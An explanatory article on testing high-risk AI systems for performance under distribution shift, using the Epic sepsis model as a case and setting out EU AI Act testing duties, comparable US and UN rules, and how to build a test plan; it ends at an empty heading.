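# Testing high-risk AI systems before deployment for performance under distribution shift

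## Why a good test score may not hold where the system is used

Testing for distribution shift means measuring, before an AI system is used, how well it performs on the people, equipment and conditions it will meet, which usually differ from those in its developers' data. This matters most for high-risk AI systems, which the law places under special duties because their errors can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or warns nurses that a patient is getting worse can fall into this group. Such a system normally comes with a test score, but *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) observes that models with strong scores "routinely degrade" in new environments, citing cases from medical imaging, clinical risk scoring and language processing.

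### What a test on held-out cases measures

A predictive model is a function f that takes the recorded facts about a case, X, and returns a prediction of an outcome, Y. In a hospital, X might be age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and Y might be whether the patient deteriorates. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the known outcomes of a set of past cases. A flexible model can fit those cases almost perfectly by memorising their chance details, so developers keep some cases out of training and use them for testing.

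Developers usually choose the test cases at random. In *Construction and validation of a sepsis prediction model*, Lu, Zhang and Chen (2026) split 320 patients with suspected infection from one Shanghai hospital 7:3, which leaves about 96 patients for the test. (Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.) A random split guards against memorisation because the test patients were not used in training. But it also means that both groups come from the same wards and the same months, with the same laboratory machines and doctors' habits.

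The score therefore estimates the model's average error over the joint distribution P(X,Y) that produced the source data. A hospital considering buying the system needs the average error over a different distribution, that of its own patients, the target population. Ulichney and Coston call this the target risk and write it E_T[ℓ(f(X),Y)], where ℓ assigns a number to each error and E_T is the average over the target population. A larger random test set from the source gives a more precise estimate of the source average but does not bring the two averages closer together.

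### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the source distribution and the target distribution. The standard vocabulary comes from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

- Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The new hospital admits older patients, but an 80-year-old with a given set of readings runs the same risk in both places.
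- Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Deterioration is rarer at the new hospital, but the patients who are about to deteriorate show the same signs.
- Under concept shift, which Ulichney and Coston call conditional shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. The new hospital treats infections sooner, so the same readings lead to deterioration less often.

Concept shift can also arise when the cases are the same but people define the outcome differently. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news, where the same article changes category depending on the newspaper's location. A similar problem arises when hospitals use different criteria to count sepsis cases.

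These kinds of shift can be hard to tell apart in data. If older people deteriorate more often, an older intake raises P(Y) as well as changing P(X). If deterioration becomes rarer, abnormal readings also become rarer, so P(X) changes along with P(Y). A hospital therefore cannot tell from a lower deterioration rate alone which shift it has. Real changes can also be mixtures. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes one, "sparse joint shift", in which the joint distribution of the outcome and a few features changes, but the distribution of the remaining features given the outcome and those few stays the same.

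### The same system at two hospitals

A hypothetical system monitors inpatients and raises an alert when it predicts that a patient will deteriorate. Its developers trained and tested it at hospital A, where 10% of patients deteriorate. Its sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alert) is 80%, and its specificity (the share of stable patients who don't) is 90%. Hospital B now wants to use the system, but only 4% of its patients deteriorate. This example assumes a pure label shift, so sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals.

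| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 32 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 8 |
| Patients who stay stable | 900 | 960 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 90 | 96 |
| Errors in all | 20 + 90 = 110 (11.0%) | 8 + 96 = 104 (10.4%) |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80 / 170 = 47% | 32 / 128 = 25% |

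Accuracy goes up slightly, and yet the alerts have become far less useful. At hospital A a nurse meets roughly one false alert for each correct one, and at hospital B three. With π for the deterioration rate, accuracy is 0.8π + 0.9(1 − π), or 0.9 − 0.1π, so a fall of six percentage points in π moves it by only 0.6 of a point. The share of correct alerts, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is

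0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π))

and here π multiplies the whole numerator. Accuracy is a poor guide to such a system in any case. Software that never raised an alert would be 90% accurate at hospital A and 96% accurate at hospital B, ahead of the real system in both places, while finding nobody.

Hospital B is also a mild case, because sensitivity and specificity did not change. They often depend on who the patients are. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined a commercial sepsis alert over 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Sensitivity was 35% and specificity 99% among patients under 34, compared with 67% and 68% among those over 69. Given the sepsis rate in each age group, the error rate was about 1% for the youngest patients, 32% for the oldest and 13% overall. Patients over 69 made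 up about a quarter of the stays. At a hospital with twice that share and no difference within each age group, covariate shift alone would raise the overall error rate to about 19%, with the model and the disease unchanged.

### Selective labels

The discussion so far assumes that somebody knows Y for each test case. Often, though, an earlier decision determined whose outcome could be observed, a problem known as selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and describes encountering the problem as a consultant on small loans. Repayment records existed only for applicants whom loan officers had approved. When the software would have refused someone the officer approved, the records showed whether that person defaulted, but when it would have approved someone the officer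 refused, there was no loan to check.

Bail decisions limit the test data in the same way. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have missed the court date. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) shows that a test on the available records measures E[(Y − μ(X))² | Z = 1], where Y is the outcome, μ(X) is the prediction, and Z = 1 marks the people whose outcomes are visible. The test therefore measures error only among defendants released under past decisions, although the system will score all defendants once it is in use.

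A less visible version of this problem occurs in hospitals. Several definitions of sepsis rely on laboratory tests such as blood cultures, so, as *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) points out, a patient without a test result is negative by definition. The outcome is recorded but may be wrong. If such a patient did have sepsis, an alert counts as a false alarm and the absence of an alert counts as a success. A model can then score well by tracking which patients doctors choose to test. If a second hospital orders cultures more readily, its records will show a different relation between readings and sepsis even where the disease behaves identically. This is why selective labels can produce an apparent conditional shift, as Ulichney and Coston note.

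### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of a test score that did not hold in use is a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The alert used a form of logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of a patient's data, with the same weights at every hospital. Epic reported in its own documents that the alert's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

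In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They reviewed the scores it had calculated every 15 minutes for adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The data covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Of the 6,971 stays that set off an alert, 843 (12%) involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could help most.

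Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning needed before use, and that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to catch more cases and accepts more false alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but it could not have caught any of the two-thirds of cases the model missed. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which already covers every possible threshold.

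The two sides' different definitions of sepsis explain the gap better. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic took its cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the article that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. Much of the gap may therefore be concept shift created by redefining Y. Later results fit this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's study in which the first version of the model reached an AUROC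 of 0.83 against diagnosis codes, though at a different hospital. It also cites work in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers kept only predictions from before treatment began. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) concludes from similar figures that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis rather than patients' physiology.

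The first version of the Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic has since replaced this model. The second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. The old version ran in the background on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each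 site to give 60% sensitivity.

| Second version, by health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Specificity | Correct alerts | Threshold (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 35 |

These real data show the same effect as the example of hospitals A and B. The system ranked patients best at MetroHealth and gave the fewest false alerts per stable patient there, yet a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. The thresholds do not transfer between hospitals either. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would catch fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

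These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance, for two reasons. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The alerts were also live, and a doctor who orders a culture because of an alert makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but report that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch.

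Dutta and colleagues avoided that second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Over 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts hospital group, a locally trained second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three sepsis definitions they applied. Under the definition used in training, the AUROC was 0.89, and 20% of alerts were correct at 60% sensitivity. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, with 14% to 20% of alerts correct, so this time the model performed at least as well as the developer had reported. Dutta and colleagues suggest local training as the likely reason, which makes sense because a hospital that trains the model on its own recent patients is training it on a population very similar to the one it will be used on.

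Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local training and still found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used the highest score per patient, the usual method. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%. The usual method depends on knowing when sepsis began to choose which score to count, and clinicians don't know this when they use the system. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the first version, compared with 95 running the second.

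## What the law requires to be tested, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to test high-risk AI systems, but the testing duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. It changed many parts of the Act but not the wording of the main testing rules. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital, bank or employer, is a deployer.

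### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets two conditions for the first case. The system must be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an independent assessment of the product before sale. Many medical devices meet both conditions.

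The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is on a list. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers among its examples. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But this exception doesn't cover any system that profiles people, so most software that scores applicants or borrowers does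 not qualify.

The alert system at hospitals A and B would normally be high-risk through the product route, because EU medical-device law generally requires an independent assessment of software that informs treatment. If an emergency department used such software to decide whom to see first, the software could also fall under Annex III, which lists emergency triage. When both routes apply, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure for the product.

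Either way, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* has a checklist that covers it immediately after whether the software is an AI system. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The specification includes what the provider writes in the instructions for use (the document that providers must give deployers), the technical documentation and sales material.

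### Tests before market entry, against thresholds set in advance

Article 9 obliges the provider to manage the system's risks throughout its life, and testing is part of that work. In the European Commission's *Article 9*, the testing rules are in paragraphs 6 to 8:

- Under paragraph 6, the provider must test in order to find the most suitable risk measures. The tests must also ensure that the system performs "consistently" for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements for high-risk systems.
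- Paragraph 7 allows tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial in a working hospital under the rules of Article 60, but does not demand them.
- Paragraph 8 lets the provider test at any suitable point in development, but some testing must happen before the system goes on the market or into service. The provider has to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

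Because test results guide the choice of risk measures, a single test at the end of development is not enough. Suppose a test on hospital B's patients shows three false alerts for each correct one. The provider can then raise the alert threshold, retrain the model or restrict the system to certain wards, and Article 9(5) requires it to continue taking such measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider that learns of the problem a week before launch has few of these options left.

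Fixing the metrics in advance also prevents providers from choosing a metric after seeing the results. The alert system is slightly more accurate at hospital B than at hospital A, but far fewer of its alerts are correct at hospital B. A provider that could choose its metric afterward could publish the accuracy figure and call the system stable.

The Act does not define what makes a threshold "probabilistic". It could mean a minimum rate, such as a sensitivity of at least 75%, or a minimum that the provider must show is met with a stated degree of confidence. Suppose a test at hospital B includes 40 patients who deteriorate, and the system catches 32 of them. The measured sensitivity is 80%, which passes under the first reading. But with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so the test has not shown at that confidence level that the true sensitivity is above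 75%, and the system fails under the second. The stricter reading seems better, since "probabilistic" would add almost nothing to "threshold" if it only meant a rate. However, no official text settles the question, and the provider chooses the minimum under either reading.

### Test data that match the setting

The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the requirements for data. Its third paragraph requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose, and to have suitable statistical properties with regard to the people on whom the system will be used. The fourth paragraph comes closest to addressing distribution shift. It requires data sets to take into account the particular features of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, to the extent that the intended purpose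 requires it.

The Act does not define these four adjectives, but the sepsis cases provide examples of each. Patients' ages and illnesses differ between places, and an emergency department is a different context from a surgical ward. How readily doctors order blood cultures is behaviour. Using an alert to call an emergency team gives it a different function from using it to plan the morning round. So the wording covers changes in the mix of patients, which are covariate or label shift, and changes in medical practice, which can produce concept shift.

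Another part of Article 10, more directly relevant to concept shift, requires providers to write down their assumptions about what the data are supposed to "measure and represent". A company in Epic's position would have to record that it had taken its sepsis cases from billing codes. It would also have to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to close them.

Under Article 42(1), a provider that has trained and tested its system on data reflecting the intended setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4). Using data from the setting is therefore the safest way to comply, though the presumption implies that a provider may also try to show compliance by other means, such as reweighting data from elsewhere.

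One sentence of Article 10(3) weakens all this by letting the provider meet the quality criteria with a combination of data sets instead of with each one. That is sensible for collecting data, because no single hospital has patients of every kind, but it also encourages providers to report pooled results. In a pool of 1,000 patients from hospital A and 1,000 from hospital B, the system raises 298 alerts, of which 112 (38%) are correct. That percentage is wrong for both hospitals and far too high for B, yet Article 10 does not forbid a provider from publishing it alone. To show the consistent performance that Article 9(6) requires, a provider would have to report results for each hospital, because an average can hide the differences between them.

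### Accuracy and robustness under Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. Paragraph 4 adds that it must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 2 does not specify how to measure these qualities, but directs the Commission to work with specialist bodies to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

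Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare these provisions with the technical literature. They conclude that robustness in the Act corresponds to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, the ability to keep performing when data shift or contain noise. One of their examples of a shift is a hospital buying a new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5.

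This reading is convincing for equipment but less so for populations. A hospital whose patients are older than those in the source data has no error or fault, and calling its patients an "inconsistency" strains the word. Still, a provider would gain little by arguing that paragraph 4 covers broken sensors, missing laboratory values and incompatible software but not differences in patients, because paragraph 1 requires appropriate accuracy without mentioning faults, and Article 10(4) deals explicitly with the setting.

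Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues treat the stricter phrase as a specification of the general one. They add that providers have to consider the intended purpose and the state of the art, and may balance the requirements against each other. "As resilient as possible" therefore can't mean maximizing resilience regardless of the other requirements. For example, a system that raised an alert for every patient would never miss a case in any hospital, but it wouldn't help staff tell which patients need attention.

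Nolte and colleagues also find that the Act does not define consistent performance. They suggest measuring it by the variance of a metric over time, but note that nobody has specified how low the variance must be for performance to count as consistent. Researchers usually measure robustness as the difference between a metric's value on the original data and its value on shifted data. Nolte and colleagues warn that the result depends on the metric. The alert system is perfectly robust between hospitals A and B when measured by accuracy, but the share of its alerts that are correct falls by almost half.

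They also point out that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. Besides the model, a hospital alert includes the connections that bring in laboratory results, the rules for filling in missing values and the screen on which the nurse sees the warning. A provider that exports clean data from hospital B and runs the model on them in its own office has tested none of these other parts. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider needs to assess each component separately and derive the whole system's performance from the results. That may be a useful way to find faults, but Article 9(6) refers to testing high-risk AI systems, and components that work separately can still fail when combined.

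### Does this amount to a duty to test for distribution shift?

The Act does not use the term "distribution shift". Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so readers can check those articles. Any duty to test for distribution shift has to come from the Act's other wording, and the case for such a duty is fairly strong.

Article 9(6) of the EU AI Act requires tests which ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, which by definition includes the specific context and conditions of use. The tests must also ensure compliance with the other requirements, one of which is that the test data take the setting into account. To test the system for its intended purpose, a provider whose source data differ foreseeably from the intended setting therefore has to find out whether the difference harms performance. Testing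 on a random split of the source data would be enough only if those data already resembled every setting for which the provider offers the system. For example, the single-hospital test of Lu and colleagues' Shanghai sepsis model would not be enough to put the model on sale to hospitals across Europe.

The provider writes the intended purpose, which is an obvious weakness. It could restrict the alert system to hospitals where 8% to 12% of patients deteriorate, which would exclude hospital B, with 4%. To some extent this serves the law's purpose, since hospital B can see from an honest restriction that it shouldn't rely on the test results. But sales material also counts towards the intended purpose, so a company that markets its alert to every hospital in Europe cannot rely on a narrower statement in the instructions. Article 9(2) also requires providers to evaluate the risks of reasonably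 foreseeable misuse, which would include use in a hospital slightly outside the stated range.

However, the duty has limits. Article 9(3) confines it to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The words "sufficiently" and "appropriate" leave room for judgement, and the Act sets no maximum for the loss of performance between one setting and another. Most importantly, the Act does not require a test at each deployer's site, so a provider that has tested at a good range of hospitals may sell to another without testing there. The new hospital must follow the instructions for use and, where it controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but it does not have to measure accuracy on its own patients before it starts using the system. This is a serious gap for a system like the Epic model, whose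 alert thresholds did not transfer from one hospital group to another.

If a deployer makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, one that the original assessment did not foresee, it becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25 and takes over the duty to test it. A hospital that retrains an alert on its own patients' data may take on this duty unless the original provider planned for the retraining. Under changes the European Parliament and Council made in 2026, the original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing and validation. The only exception is if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

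### When the duties begin

The testing duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The amending regulation postponed both dates, citing delays with standards and national authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace parts of the Act |
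| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for Annex III systems, such as hiring and credit software |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on the market before the start date |

The new dates will not move again automatically if the standards are still missing, although the regulation requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time.

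The relevant date for the hospital alert is normally 2 August 2028, but what will apply then is not completely certain. For some products, including medical devices, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The limits must not lower the overall level of protection, so medical-device makers will probably still have to test, but the detailed rules may come from device law. Machinery has left the main system. Its testing rules will come through the EU's machinery regulation, which the Commission must supplement with equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

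If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the start date, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. This exemption lasts until the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by a deadline in 2030.

This rule is odd for distribution shift, because performance depends on both the design and the patients, as the first Epic model showed. A provider could sell the alert system to hospital A in July 2028 and to hospital B in 2029, with no duty under the Act to test it for B's patients, because the design has stayed the same. The rule also gives providers a reason not to improve an old system, since a significant improvement would make the testing duties apply.

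Once the requirements apply, a provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk system on the EU market without meeting them. A provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

### The missing standards

The AI Act, like most EU product laws, states goals and leaves the details to technical standards. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard when the EU's Official Journal cites it for this purpose. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not must prove compliance another way.

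Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the Act by 30 April 2025. By July 2026, more than a year after that deadline, they had published the standard on quality management, EN 18286, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's standards portal. The same list shows that the standards on risk management, data sets, bias, cybersecurity and several other subjects were still under development.

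The Official Journal has since cited EN 18286, a quality management standard, which covers how a company organises its work. The Act expects a provider's quality system to include procedures for testing and validation. A company that follows the standard should therefore have someone in charge of tests and a record of what they did, but it could still test on the wrong patients.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, comes closer. It went out for comment in May 2026 and has a chapter on testing that covers the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The draft notes in its definitions that performance is evaluated in the context of use and that the conditions can make a significant difference. But it requires providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify acceptable levels. Even the finished standard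 will not set a limit on how many points of sensitivity a sepsis alert may lose between hospitals.

Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. The three-part framework on trustworthy AI in the July list covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but not accuracy or robustness. Those two became separate work items only in August 2026, so the standards that matter most for Article 15 will probably be among the last published. The list does include a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, which would help the maker of a system that reads X-rays more than the maker of an alert based on pulse and blood tests.

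Until then, providers can use published international standards, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks and the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. Following these standards gives no presumption of compliance with the Act, but they help show the state of the art, which Article 8 requires providers to take into account. Providers can also use the draft prEN 18228 as a template for a test plan, though its text may change.

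Providers can also start work under the Act before the standards arrive, and that work would still be useful under any plausible future standard. A provider can already describe the kinds of hospital it intends to serve, choose its metrics and thresholds, and record the date it did so. It can then collect test data from those kinds of hospital, note which kinds are missing, and report the results for each kind separately.

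### Federal agencies, medical devices and automated driving

Rules elsewhere place the duty to test on different organisations. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs AI in federal agencies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car within a motorway lane without the driver's input.

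| Rules | Must tests reflect the place of use? | Who must test | If the tests are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the settings in the intended purpose, but not at each site | Provider | No lawful sale, possible fines |
| M-25-21 | Yes, through the real-world outcomes that the agency expects | Federal agency | The agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
| FDA | Yes, for the intended patients, mostly through guidance | Manufacturer | The FDA can refuse permission to sell |
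| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes, for the declared driving conditions | Manufacturer and approval authority | No approval for the vehicle type |

M-25-21 is the only one of these that puts the main duty on the user. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and prepare plans to reduce its risks, and both the tests and the plans must reflect expected real-world outcomes. If hospital B belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the department couldn't rely only on the developer's results from hospital A. An agency without access to the code or data must still test the system by other methods, such as querying it and observing its answers, or sending the vendor test data and getting the results back.

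Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. The memorandum allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement in writing, for example where meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations, and it exempts small pilot projects under certain conditions. It is also vaguer than the 2024 memorandum it replaced, which called for test conditions to resemble the conditions of use as closely as possible. It does not bind private hospitals, so it would not have applied to most users of the Epic model.

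The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software, published in draft in January 2025, recommends but does not require that manufacturers validate a device on data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients, and that they report results for subgroups. Manufacturers may propose a different method. Since February 2026, the agency's binding quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to plan validation in advance, including the methods, acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a reason for the sample size. This is close to what Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires.

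The FDA has also dealt with local retraining more directly than the EU. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to a device, including changes that differ between clinical sites, together with the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This arrangement would suit a sepsis alert that each hospital retrains on its own patients, if the alert counts as a device. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its advice.

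The vehicle rules check the manufacturer's work most thoroughly. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer declares the conditions in which the system can operate, such as types of road, speeds and weather, and provides evidence that the system is safe in them. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then audits that evidence and runs tests on a track. The technical service chooses the exact test parameters, which makes it harder to design a car just to pass the tests. The assessment must also include driving in real traffic. It covers a vehicle type, so nobody has to repeat the tests in every city where the car will be driven.

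The EU AI Act's testing requirements do not apply directly to AI in cars. For cars and some other products, lawmakers are to write equivalent requirements into each sector's own laws. The UN's vehicle forum has also prepared a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after governments receive formal notice, so this one is very unlikely to bind any manufacturer before 2027.

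## Writing the test plan: conditions of use, measures, pass marks and sample size

A test plan sets out, before anyone has seen a result, the conditions in which people will use the system, how the provider will measure its performance, what result counts as a pass and how many cases the test needs. The EU AI Act requires providers to set metrics and thresholds in advance and to use data that take the setting of use into account, so a dated plan is also good evidence of compliance. The provider has to decide the parts in this order, because the number of cases depends on the pass mark, the pass mark depends on the measure, and the measure depends on the conditions of use.

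### Listing the conditions of use

The plan starts by listing the people, sites, devices, staff practices and seasons that the system will encounter, plus any changes the provider can foresee. Engineers who build automated vehicles write a similar list, called the operational design domain, of the conditions in which a driving system should function, such as types of road, weather and times of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two standards for such lists, the British PAS 1883 of 2020 and the international ISO 34503 of 2023.

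The method also works outside road traffic. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) argues that all software has an operational design domain that follows from its design. In aviation, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), engineers give each subsystem its own domain, a portion of the conditions for the whole product. A provider can do the same for each part of a hospital alert. The software that collects laboratory results may work for any patient, while the model may need a blood count, which rules out patients who have just arrived.

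A list of the conditions for which the provider designed the system is not enough, however. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) criticises the usual definition, from the engineering body SAE, because it does not relate the design domain to the wider operational domain around it. A test for distribution shift needs that comparison, and it also needs to know what the source data contain. For the alert system, part of the plan might look like this (the entries are invented):

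| Condition | Source data (hospital A) | Expected at hospital B | Shift the gap could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration rate | 10% | 4% | Label shift |
| Age | Few patients over 80 | Many patients over 80 | Covariate shift |
| Devices | Bedside monitors | Wristbands that read the pulse slightly high | Concept shift |
| Staff practice | Blood tests every day | Blood tests only when a doctor is worried | Concept shift |
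| Season | April to September | All year, including the influenza season | Covariate and label shift |
| Foreseeable change | Old laboratory analyser | New analyser next year | Concept shift, if its readings differ |

The wristbands cause concept shift because a patient with a recorded pulse of 110 now has a lower true pulse, so the same record indicates less risk. For each gap, the provider can collect test data from the new condition, simulate it or exclude it from the intended purpose. The calculations below still assume only label shift, so sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%. A real plan cannot assume this, because the test is partly meant to check whether it is true.

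Developers may not know enough to fill in such a table. The nurses at hospital B, for example, will know more about the wristbands than the provider does. *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study of how an automotive supplier defines the operating context of its machine-learning systems, found undocumented assumptions, no common standard across the industry and too little involvement of the developers who build the functions. A plan should therefore name the person who supplied each entry.

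The plan also needs to state how common each condition is in use, because the mix of conditions in a test affects the result even when every condition is covered. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester who reverses the numbers measures 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%.

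In a complex setting, nobody can state how often each combination of conditions occurs. Wiesbrock, whose main example is automatic trains, asks only for the frequency of each separate condition and a simple description of how the conditions depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the frequency of each combination, and testers draw cases in proportion to those frequencies. They should keep subdividing the conditions until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each class, although Wiesbrock admits that there is hardly a systematic way to do this. A proportional sample also contains few cases of any rare condition, so if the new wristbands are in use on one small ward, the plan should set a separate minimum number of patients for that ward.

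### Choosing measures

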